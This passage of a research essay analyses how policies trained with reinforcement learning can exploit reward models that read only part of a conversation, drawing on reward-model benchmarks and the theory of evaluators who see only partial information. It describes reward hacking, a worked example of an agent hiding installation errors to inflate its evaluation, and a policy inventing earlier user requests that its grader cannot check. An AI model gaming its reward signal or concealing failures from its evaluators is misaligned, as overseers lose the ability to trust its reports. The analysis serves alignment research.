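# How policies exploit reward models that read too little of a conversation

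## What does it mean for a reward model to read too little of a conversation?

Developers of chat assistants usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes replies. A second model, the *reward model*, scores them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more common. In a long conversation, the policy usually receives everything back to the first message, while the reward model may receive only the last few messages (its *window*), or may receive all of them but make little use of the early ones. A reward model is *context-limited* when its score depends little or not at all on a part of the conversation that matters for quality. A policy trained on such scores could learn to neglect that part.

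Suppose a user is writing a small charity's annual report with an assistant's help. In the first message, the user explains that two donors, the Harlow family and a bakery named Penrose's, gave on condition that the charity never name them in print. The next ten turns are about budget tables, photo captions and the chair's letter. At the twelfth turn, the user asks for a thank-you paragraph for the back page. One candidate reply thanks both donors by name, with a warm line about each. Another thanks "everyone who gave this year" and is a little flat.

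A reward model whose window covers the last four turns receives the request, the candidate reply and some discussion of captions. Judged on those turns alone, the paragraph with the names is better because it is warmer and more specific. The donors' condition makes that paragraph unusable, but it lies outside the window, so even a highly capable reward model can't account for it. The condition is an *early constraint*, a requirement from near the start of a conversation that should hold for the rest of it. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following in long conversations, counts a turn as a success only if the reply satisfies every constraint still active at that turn, so the paragraph with the names would fail.

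### From a score to a change in the policy

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People, or another model, read two replies to the same prompt x and pick a winner y₁ over a loser y₂. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the reward model's scores r into the probability of that choice:

P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices likely, by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose the short-window reward model gives the paragraph with the names 2.1 and the discreet one 1.3. The probability that the paragraph with the names is preferred is then 69%. If the developer included the first message in x, a reward model that took it into account might give 0.4 and 1.9, and the probability would drop to 18%.

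Other designs have the same dependence. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compares a Bradley–Terry model with two generative ones. One scores a reply from the probabilities of positive and negative judgment words, and the other picks between two replies directly. Developers also give a general language model written grading instructions and use it as a *judge*. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the basic version as a function of two inputs, the item under judgment and the context supplied with it. If that context leaves out the donors' condition, the verdict cannot reflect it.

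The score still has to change the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each score Rᵢ with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

This quantity is the *advantage*, and training makes replies with positive advantage more likely. Suppose the policy writes four thank-you paragraphs. Two name the donors and score 2.1 and 1.9; two do not and score 1.3 and 1.1. The average is 1.6, so both paragraphs with names have positive advantages, and the next version of the policy names the donors a little more often. If the reward model had scored all four the same, every advantage would have been zero and the donors' condition would have had no effect on training. This second case is called *indifference*, which means that the reward neither favors nor punishes a behavior.

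A penalty holds the policy back from chasing the score too far. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the *reference policy* (the model before reinforcement learning), and KL measures how far the policy's replies have drifted from the reference policy's. The number β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Where the reward is the same for different replies, the penalty pulls the policy toward its earlier behavior, good or bad, so equal rewards alone are no reason to expect the policy to forget that behavior.

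Rewards also differ in how much of the conversation they cover, which is separate from how much the reward model reads. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports training of both kinds. In the single-turn version, the policy writes one reply to a history from a dataset, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. This score is a *next-turn reward*, which doesn't depend on anything that happens later. In the multi-turn version, the policy converses with a simulated user, the reward model scores each reply given the conversation up to that point, and the average of those scores is the reward for the whole run. This average is a *trajectory reward*. If the charity's user protests at turn thirteen and the conversation goes badly, a trajectory reward can reflect that, but a next-turn reward for turn twelve can't.

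The wider coverage has a drawback, because many replies are now trained on a single number. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains an agent to take notes as it works through long material, computes one advantage per trajectory and applies it to every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote. An early note can thus earn credit for a correct final answer, but every useless note in the same run gets the same credit.

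How much of a conversation a reward covers is independent of how much the reward model reads. A next-turn reward can come from a reward model that reads all twelve turns. A trajectory reward can be the average of twelve scores, each based on a window of four turns, in which case the user's protest can affect the reward only if it appears in one of those windows.

### Where the early turns get lost

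The simplest way to lose them is to cut the history before scoring, which is ordinary practice in evaluation. *Raincheck* (2026), a paper on faster inference for models that handle images, uses a benchmark, ConvBench, whose judge receives a description of the image, the current question and two answers, but no earlier dialogue. The judge is instructed not to "infer or penalize unseen prior answers." That is sensible for judging a single turn. As a training reward for long conversations, the same setup would give the charity's policy no reason to remember the donors.

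Truncated training conversations are easy to confuse with a reward model that reads too little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting conversations to their first user turn and judging the policy's reply against a fixed reference answer. The policy probably answers that same opening message. If so, the judge has all the context the policy had. The policy gets no practice at later turns, but that is a problem with single-turn training, not with how much the reward model reads.

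A reward model can also receive the entire history and make little use of it, a problem that a longer context window does not fix. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave judges pairs of complete trajectories from tool-using agents. When a user changed the request midway, weak judges often preferred the run that had carried out the original plan. Judges also often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of a long run of harmless turns. In other work, masking most of the context barely lowered reward model accuracy. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, found that such models gave attention to irrelevant passages and too little to passages that a gradient-based measure marked as influential.

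A reward model can also read less reliably as conversations get longer. It may weigh an early constraint correctly in a short exchange but fail to do so when the same constraint is followed by 30,000 more tokens.

Finally, the reward may cover only some turns even when the reward model reads the whole conversation. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a safety model designed to judge the last response in a conversation. Its test conversations can contain a violation at any turn, so the evaluation runs the model after every assistant turn, each time with the full history up to that point, and labels the conversation unsafe if any run returns "unsafe." If a developer ran the model only once, at the end, it would read the whole conversation but judge only the last reply.

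### How accuracy changes with length

The effect of length has been measured the most, and the best-known results appear to disagree. Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench, a set of 1,900 examples in which a judge must choose between or rank replies given a long context. They first ran a controlled test on two tasks, questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning over a long text, with 150 pairs at each of seven lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Below 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and one was right on nearly all the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, every judge scored below 50%, which is chance. That length is roughly 3,000 English words, which a twelve-turn conversation can easily reach. No judge scored consistently above 50% at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens.

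A score of 0% on a two-way choice is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the shortfall seems to come from judges that stopped following the required answer format on long inputs, so their verdicts were unusable. Others gave explanations that contradicted their own choices. Both failures make a judge less useful as a training signal, but they are different from consistently preferring the wrong reply.

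*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, found a milder problem. It tested 13 language models as judges. Each judge saw a context of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and two records of how a model had updated its notes while working through that context, along with the outcome of each. The judge then had to choose the better record. Most judges kept their accuracy above 50% up to 64,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, the best overall, fell from 70.9% at 8,000 tokens to 68.8% at 128,000.

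Newer judges explain part of the difference. Four models appear in the length breakdowns of both benchmarks, though, and their scores show that the task matters as well:

| Judge | Long-RewardBench, 4K tokens | Long-RewardBench, 128K | MemoryRewardBench, 8K | MemoryRewardBench, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 36.5% | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 80.8% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
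| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 25.2% | 59.0% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% | 49.6% | 45.1% | 26.4% |

As length increases, Llama-3.3-70B loses about half its accuracy on both benchmarks, while Qwen2.5-72B improves on one and declines on the other. The Long-RewardBench columns come from the full set of pairwise tasks, where Llama-3.3-70B is right three times in four at 4,000 tokens, so the collapse at that length is specific to the two controlled tasks and not a general threshold. The mix of tasks also changes with length. Of the 140 safety pairs, 107 are in the 4,000-token group and none is above 16,000, so differences within a row of the table partly reflect different kinds of question.

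The material being judged also differs. In the controlled test, a judge has to find the passage that settles the question somewhere in a long text. In running notes, many such passages have already been extracted, so a judge can probably do fairly well by comparing two sets of notes. Tang and colleagues found that topic labels on the notes raised accuracy further, which is consistent with this explanation.

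Even so, judges struggled with long conversations on the milder benchmark. When the experimenters swapped the order of the two records, most of the judges they checked could not keep their verdicts consistent beyond 32,000 tokens. Multi-turn dialogue was the hardest of the three task types. In one dialogue setting, both records led to a correct answer, but one had skipped updates for some turns. The best of the 13 judges scored only 45.9% there. A forgetful policy would probably make a similar error, dropping a turn without visibly harming the final answer.

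The strongest judges no longer show the collapse seen in 2025, but some cheap ones still do. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current judges on 243 Long-RewardBench items. GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning scored 83.1% at 4,000 tokens and 80.5% at 32,000. Kev-4B, a small model that returns a verdict without writing any text, fell from 78.0% to 56.1% over the same range, and to 44.4% at 64,000 tokens, where the test had only nine items. Two other models, with windows of 32,000 tokens, rejected most of the longest inputs, and the test counted each rejection as an error.

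Cheap judges matter most for training. Subramanian notes that frontier judges with extended reasoning are slow and expensive when reinforcement learning calls them thousands of times per batch. *MEMENTO* used a 14-billion-parameter judge for training and a far larger one for evaluation.

None of these accuracy figures shows the direction of the errors, which determines whether a policy learns something bad. A judge with 50% accuracy and random mistakes adds noise to the advantages, which slows learning but doesn't teach any particular habit. The policy drifts toward naming the donors only if the mistakes favor naming them, as they do when the judge scores the names as warmth. Wang and colleagues observed a bias of this kind in agent judges, which preferred completed but outdated plans. Accuracy by length alone is not evidence of such a bias.

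### What counts as exploitation

*Exploitation*, or *reward hacking*, means that training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues define a proxy gap, the true value of a reply minus the score it gets, and describe reward hacking as a shift toward replies that score high and are worth less. They also cite a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which true performance must fall. They list restricted context windows among the causes of the gap, because a compressed reward can give the same score to very different behaviors.

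Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers track a second measure that the policy did not train on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* compares the reward model's score with MindEval, a separate benchmark, over the course of multi-turn training, and concludes that multi-turn reinforcement learning alone does not prevent reward hacking. *MEMENTO* reports frequent hacking of the training judge in early experiments, so its evaluation uses a different judge. When the reward model reads only part of a conversation, the second measure must also read all of it. A second judge with the same four-turn window would also give the paragraph with the donors' names a high score, and both scores would rise together.

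Finding a bad habit in a finished model falls well short of this test. A released assistant that names the donors at turn twelve may have done so just as often before reinforcement learning. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's replies in multi-turn conversations with its replies to equivalent single-turn prompts, which isolates a weakness specific to long conversations but doesn't show what caused it. *SEQUOR* measures constraint following turn by turn and drops the oldest text when a conversation exceeds a model's context length. After that point, a model could violate a constraint simply because the constraint was no longer in its input, whatever reward the developers had used.

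Better evidence would come from comparing two policies that start from the same reference policy and train on the same data, with reward models that differ only in how much of the conversation they use. If the policy trained with the short-window reward model breaks constraints from early in the conversation more often than the other, and its reward rose throughout training, the reward model is probably the cause.

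A policy that exploits a reward model that reads too little of a conversation may drop early constraints, contradict its earlier answers, restate or re-ask what the conversation has already settled, or behave well only in the turns that the reward covers. Much the same failures could occur without exploitation, either because the underlying model can't reliably use text from much earlier in the conversation or because the policy was trained only on single turns.

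## How can a reward that misses early turns teach a policy to ignore them?

The policy chooses its next reply, y, using the whole conversation so far, h. The reward model scores that reply using only w(h), the part of h inside its window, so the reward is r(w(h), y). If two conversations differ only before the window, they have the same w(h), and the same reply earns the same reward in both.

Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in the first message and asks at turn twelve for a satay sauce, which normally contains peanuts. The reward model's window covers only the last four turns, which don't mention the allergy. A second user has no allergy, but their conversation ends with the same four turns. The policy can distinguish the two users but the reward model can't, so any choice of r that favors a peanut-free sauce for the first user also favors it for the second.

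Whether this does harm depends on how breaking the constraint changes the visible score. If a violation scores higher, training pushes the policy toward it, which is *active pressure*. If the score is the same either way, the reward creates no pressure in either direction. If the user repeats the constraint inside the window ("nut-free, please"), the reward model has the information it needs to score the response correctly. Sometimes a peanut dish scores poorly for an unrelated reason, and training then protects the allergic user by accident.

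### When breaking the constraint scores higher

The numbers here are illustrative. The policy writes four satay sauce recipes, two with peanuts and two without. A reward model that reads only the window gives the peanut sauces higher scores because they are closer to what people expect of satay. A reward model that reads the whole conversation scores the cooking the same way but subtracts 1 point from each unsafe reply.

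| Reply | Score from window | Advantage | Score from full conversation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut sauce, detailed | 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Peanut sauce, brief | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Sunflower-seed sauce | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Coconut sauce | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |

Each advantage in the table is a score minus the group's average. With the short window, training makes both peanut sauces more likely. With the full conversation, all four advantages change sign, so training makes the peanut sauces less likely.

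GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which preserves signs but removes the scale. If the four scores were ten times closer together, the final advantages would be the same. So when nothing else separates the replies, a weak preference over what the reward model can see can affect the update as much as a strong one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that updates of this kind depend more on relative ranks than on absolute rewards.

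If a policy occasionally suggests a peanut sauce to a user who mentioned an allergy before the reward model's window, and those replies score well, training reinforces them. The policy doesn't need to know where the window ends. But if it never suggests peanuts to an allergic user, training has no violation to reinforce. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes in their training environments without being instructed to. One of its four test games concerned compliance that depends on context.

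How far the habit can grow depends on the KL penalty. For the standard objective, the best possible policy has an exact form:

π*(y | h) = π_ref(y | h) · exp(r(w(h), y) / β) / Z(h)

Z(h) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which gives log π* = log π_ref + r/β + a constant. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that this optimum is unique.

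Now treat all peanut sauces as one class with reward 0.85 and all safe sauces as another with reward 0.55, the averages from the table. The formula becomes a rule about odds:

odds of a violation after training = odds before × exp((0.85 − 0.55) / β)

Suppose the reference policy offers peanuts to the allergic user 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With β = 0.1, the multiplier on those odds is e³, or about 20, so the violation rate rises to about 69%. A starting rate of 1% would rise to 17%, and 0.1% would rise to 2%. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.3, the 10% rate would rise only to 23%. With the full-conversation scores and β = 0.1, the 10% rate would fall to about 0.01%.

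*Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats the penalty as a force during training. In its model of good and bad answers, the penalty pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back toward their value under the reference policy, in proportion to how far they have moved. If the reward gap pushes the log-odds up at a constant rate, the two forces balance at the same 69%. A run that stops early would not reach that level.

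The formula also shows that the trained policy still responds to the early turns, so "ignore" is not quite the right word. Suppose the reference policy uses peanuts 90% of the time for the user without an allergy. Training multiplies those odds by 20 as well, taking the rate above 99%. The allergy still lowers the odds of peanuts by a factor of 81, just as it did before training. In this idealized case, the reward outweighs the allergy's effect without removing it, so the policy should still be able to state the allergy correctly when asked.

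### Where the visible preference comes from

If the developer cuts the early turns after labeling but before fitting the reward model, the model could learn to prefer peanuts even if every labeler read the whole conversation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model.

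Suppose 95% of people who ask for satay have no allergy, and the labelers choose correctly every time. The peanut sauce wins 95% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in its favor. The severity of the harm to the other 5% doesn't affect this gap, because a comparison records which reply won and not by how much. If the peanut sauce were worth 1 point more than the safe sauce to most users and 100 points less to allergic ones, its average advantage would be −4.05 points. A model fitted to numerical ratings would therefore score the safe sauce higher, but it would do so for all users, since it still couldn't distinguish between them.

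Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general version. With hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. In their example, an assistant helps college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

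They tested the effect on real preference data, in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include the instruction each labeler had followed. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply 3.7% of the time, while one trained on both sets of labels preferred it about 25% of the time. The experiment did not train a policy on these reward models, and the hidden information was a labeling instruction rather than an early turn.

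### When the reward is indifferent

If peanut and safe sauces score the same, the multiplier is e⁰ = 1 and the violation rate stays at 10%. A reward model that misses the early turns therefore doesn't make violations more common by itself. But because it doesn't penalize them, several ordinary features of training can raise the rate.

One way is through competition for space in the reply. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a reward that covers only some of the things a person values, in a world with limited resources. They give conditions under which optimizing such a reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Space in a reply is also limited. If the policy spends two sentences warning that a brand of curry paste may contain traces of nuts, it has less room for serving suggestions. The reward model can credit the suggestions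 but not the warning, so training encourages the policy to replace the warning. Much of the apparent indifference in such rewards is probably weak pressure against the content they miss.

Random rewards can also make a policy's outputs more deterministic. Chen and colleagues found this when they studied training on math problems with a coin flip as the reward for each answer, although a simple analysis predicts no change because the advantages average to zero. They trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If outputs drift this way, a habit present in 90% of replies would probably become more fixed, while one present in 10% could disappear. The policy may also repeat itself, however much of the conversation its reward model reads. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a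 similar pressure to the objective of maximizing expected reward. The KL penalty opposes that pressure, but only if developers tune it carefully.

The KL penalty also does little to preserve uncommon habits. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that it penalizes the policy for writing things the reference policy would rarely write, but not for dropping things the reference policy sometimes wrote. Suppose the reference policy checks back with the user's first message in 10% of its replies. If the policy loses this habit completely and keeps its other replies in the same proportions, that adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the KL term. At β = 0.1, a reward gain of just over 0.01 would offset the resulting penalty.

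Habits can also spread between prompts, because one set of weights produces every reply. The exact formula misses this because it treats each conversation separately. The post *Physics of RL* describes a simple selection model of training in which patterns of reasoning that correlate with high reward grow more common throughout training. With a short-window reward, answering the last few turns as if they were the whole conversation never lowers the reward, while respecting the early turns lowers it whenever they conflict with the visible score. A few such conflicts could therefore strengthen the habit of ignoring early turns on all prompts, including those where both patterns earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues more broadly that tracking whatever the grader rewards reliably earns high reward under almost any reward function.

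Spillover can also lead the policy to respect constraints outside the window. If most constraints in the training data fall inside it, the reward model penalizes most violations, and the policy may learn to respect constraints in general. We can't tell from this account alone which effect is larger.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the theory for human evaluators. An AI system produces a sequence of events s with true return (total reward) G(s). The evaluator observes only O(s), forms a belief B about what really happened, and compares outcomes by their expected return under that belief. If the developer assumes that the evaluator saw everything, the return that training actually optimizes is

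G_obs(s) = E[G(s′)], with s′ drawn from B(· | O(s))

Let J(π) be the average true return of policy π and J_obs(π) its average observed return. With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, training favors the policy with the highest J_obs.

The evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise; the underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use their averages to define two failures, each relative to a comparison policy:

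- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but at too high a price.

In their example of overjustification, a PhD student spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem concerns a policy π_obs that is optimal for J_obs but not for J, and a policy π* that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. Relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy, average E⁺ minus average E⁻ equals J_obs − J. Writing this for both policies and subtracting gives

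[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

where E⁺ and E⁻ now stand for averages. Both brackets on the right are positive, so at least one on the left must be. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound: a worse policy can look optimal only if evaluation errors favor it by at least as much as it loses in true return.

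In their small example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The agent can log errors openly or hide them. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation raises the total to 11, an open failure lowers it to −4, and a hidden failure lowers it to −5. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with some probability and otherwise assumes the agent stopped.

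| Agent's choice | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Observed return | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Observed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The trusting evaluator rates hiding errors highest, although logging them openly is better, and this leads to deceptive inflation. The suspicious evaluator rates stopping very low, although it is the best choice. The result is overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it is not concealing anything. Lang and colleagues fitted a reward function to a simulated evaluator's choices and computed the best policy for it, which made the predicted mistake in both settings. Both settings have seven states and involve no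 language model.

Similar failures have occurred in larger systems. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In another case, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the policy learned to approach the ghost.

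### What carries over to a reward model reading a dialogue

Much of the setup fits. The policy has the full conversation, the reward model has part of it, and cutting a conversation to its last four turns is a deterministic observation. The proof doesn't need the evaluator's belief, because the equation holds for any score, and it doesn't need either policy to be optimal. If training raises a policy's score while its true quality falls, which is the stricter form of exploitation, the trained policy must show at least one of the two failures relative to the reference policy. This result covers runs that stop early or include a KL penalty.

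The theorem's two labels, deceptive inflation and overjustification, carry over less well. Adding the same number to all of a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores changes nothing in training, so the scores have no natural zero. For the allergic user, the reward model overrates peanut sauces by 1 point and rates safe ones correctly, so a policy that switches to peanut sauces shows deceptive inflation. If we subtract 2 from every score, the reward model underrates peanut sauces by 1 point and safe ones by 2, and the same switch counts as overjustification. The theorem still holds, but which label applies means little unless someone has put the scores on the same scale as true quality.

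A reward model also has no explicit belief about the turns it cannot read. Its scores reflect how often different early turns preceded similar windows in the training data, and who provided the labels. If the labelers read only the window, the theory of Lang and colleagues applies to their judgments. If they read the whole conversation and the developer cut the text later, the hidden-context result describes the reward model better. A reward model that receives the whole conversation but uses little of it most closely resembles the evaluator in Lang and Forré's later model, which has complete information but can still be wrong about what that information contains.

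Lang and colleagues assume that the agent's actions don't directly determine what the evaluator observes. This assumption fails in a dialogue, because the reward model's input includes the policy's reply and may include earlier replies too. A policy can therefore give the reward model information from an early turn by writing "since you're allergic to peanuts, I've used sunflower seeds." It could also write "as you asked earlier" about a request that the user never made, and the reward model couldn't check the claim.

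The theorem also doesn't apply to ties. If a policy that respects the allergy and one that violates it both reach the highest possible score, the truly best policy is also optimal for J_obs. When the reward scores both policies equally, the case for erosion therefore depends on the weaker arguments about drift and spillover.

Another result from the same paper explains why a frozen reward model is especially vulnerable. If the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because the evaluator's judgments would be right on average even without any observations. A frozen reward model learned from earlier replies, so its scores don't adjust when the policy starts recommending peanuts to allergic users more often.

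Finally, even a reward model that reads all twelve turns gives its score before anyone eats the sauce, so the score can't reflect how the sauce turns out. *RLHS* (2025) notes that the theory of Lang and colleagues counts only what happens during the interaction, while a user's real gain or loss often comes afterward.

### What the account predicts for each behavior

Violations of early constraints should rise during training when breaking the constraint raises the reward model's score, and they should rise more with a weaker KL penalty. They should not rise when the user has repeated the constraint inside the window. Compliance should also drop sharply at the window's edge, so that the policy follows a constraint from four turns back but often breaks the same constraint from five turns back. Spillover would blur this step, so a smooth decline with distance is weaker evidence against the account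 than a sharp step is for it. A policy trained with a full-conversation reward model should show no step in the same place. The hidden-story experiment in the next section varies the reward model's context directly.

Whether a policy contradicts itself should depend on which answer scores well at the later turn. Suppose the policy said at turn three that the sauce keeps for two weeks, and the correct answer is four days. At turn twelve it can say four days without mentioning the change, or it can add that its earlier answer was wrong. The reward model can't read the earlier answer, so it won't penalize an unmentioned change, but it may treat the admission as irrelevant and lower the score. This gives more reason to expect unacknowledged reversals than contradictions in general. If the first answer was right, a competent reward model will usually prefer it again at turn twelve, unless recent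 turns favor a different answer, for instance because the user has started to lean toward it.

A short window can reward both restating and re-asking. A summary that the user already received at turn five looks new and helpful at turn twelve, and so does a question about allergies that the user answered in the first message. This resembles overjustification, since the policy uses the user's time to make a good impression. Restating an allergy before offering a safe sauce is different, because it lets the reward model credit the safe sauce and may protect the user. The user's irritation at a repeated question comes too late to affect a next-turn reward, but under a trajectory reward a complaint can lower a later score even when the window is short. The account therefore predicts less re-asking with a trajectory reward.

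If the reward covers only the last turn, any part of an earlier turn that doesn't affect the last one has no effect on the reward. Training should therefore improve the scored turn first and change the others little. Earlier turns should get worse if that raises the last turn's score, for instance if holding back the full recipe at turn ten makes the answer at turn twelve look more complete. To behave well only in scored turns, the policy also needs some cue to which turns count. If developers pick the scored turns at random after the conversation ends, no such cue exists, and a gap in quality between scored and unscored turns should not appear.

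## Does the policy change when the reward model is shown more context?

The policy changed in most experiments that showed the reward model more context, but the clear results come from single prompts and single documents. Nobody appears to have trained policies on long conversations with reward models that differ only in how many earlier turns they read.

### Getting a reward model to use what it already receives

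A reward model that receives a whole conversation may still base its score mostly on the reply. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lost in the Context*. They trained a standard reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between chat replies. Then they deleted increasing shares of the context, starting from the beginning, and counted how often the reward model still gave the higher score to the reply that people had chosen.

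| Share of context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. With nine tenths of the context gone, the reward model kept 18.5 of its 22 points above that level.

Even a reward model that read everything perfectly might lose little when the start of the context is deleted. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark which tenths of each context mattered for judging the replies, and the relevant tenths clustered near the end. Deleting from the start therefore removes the least useful text first and the user's latest request last. The history may also matter less than expected in ordinary use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often answer real users about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. The conversations that matter here are those with an early constraint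 that one of the two replies breaks, and if there are few of them, they hardly affect an average.

A more informative test changes the context so that the right choice changes too. The RPR dataset pairs each question with two scenarios that call for opposite preferences between the same two replies. When the scenario changed, the reward model failed to switch its preference in 81% of cases. The model had not been trained on such data, so this figure may exaggerate the problem on ordinary chats, but irrelevant context can't explain it.

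One of the paper's hand-made examples comes close to testing an early constraint. A user looking for a laptop says early on that it is mainly for work and browsing. Later the user asks for models suited to office work, and the reply lists three gaming laptops. The reward model gives this reply 1.52. In a second version, the last message asks only for a few more laptops, and the earlier turn is unchanged. The same gaming laptops then score 2.36. The reward model apparently gave the user's need more weight when the last message repeated it. This is only suggestive, because Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between replies to the same conversation, and the example doesn't include a score for a suitable list.

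Dou and colleagues changed the reward model's training to fix the problem. Reward models like this one are transformers, which combine information from different tokens using weights called *attention*. The model computes its score at the final token. In the standard version, the context received between 5% and 22% of that token's attention, depending on the layer, and most of the rest went to special tokens that mark boundaries in the text. The model may use the context more than these percentages suggest, because the marker that follows the context can carry information about it.

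Their method, *AttnRM*, adds two terms to the usual objective:

maximize log σ(r_w − r_l) + (β/2)(Z_w + Z_l) − (γ/2)(J_w + J_l)

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the winning and losing replies. Z is the average strength of attention to the relevant parts of the context, and J measures how unevenly that attention is spread. The Z terms push the reward model to attend to the context, and the J terms keep that attention from concentrating on a handful of tokens. A language model picks out the relevant parts beforehand by judging each tenth of any context longer than 300 tokens. The main settings were β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. With AttnRM, the gaming laptops scored 1.37 in the original conversation and 1.41 in the altered one.

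Dou and colleagues then trained policies on both reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that GRPO adapts. GPT-4o compared the policies' replies to 100 prompts from each task:

| Task | AttnRM policy won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36 | 44 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 38 | 40 | 22 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 62 | 9 | 29 |

Excluding ties, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for each dialogue task and below 0.001 for summarization. The dialogue gains are borderline. The summarization gain is clear, but that task has no earlier turns, and its context is the post to summarize.

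Part of the gain may also have little to do with context. Against policies trained with WARM, which averages several reward models to make them more robust, the AttnRM policy won only 47 to 42 on summaries. But two results suggest that context matters. Adding AttnRM to WARM beat WARM alone on all three tasks. And when the method raised attention to the entire context without first picking out the relevant parts, its win rate over the standard reward model, ties excluded, fell from 64% to 58%. An earlier method, *RRM* (2024), used extra training data to help reward models separate features that fit the context from features that look good in any context, and improved both the reward model's accuracy and the resulting policies.

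In all of these comparisons, GPT-4o judged which reply was better overall, with instructions that emphasized harm. It did not count how many constraints each reply broke, so a policy could win with safer or more relevant replies that still ignored what the user said in the first message.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Dou and colleagues gave both reward models the same text. In a better-known experiment, the reward model's input left out the text that determined the right answer, although the paper didn't mention this.

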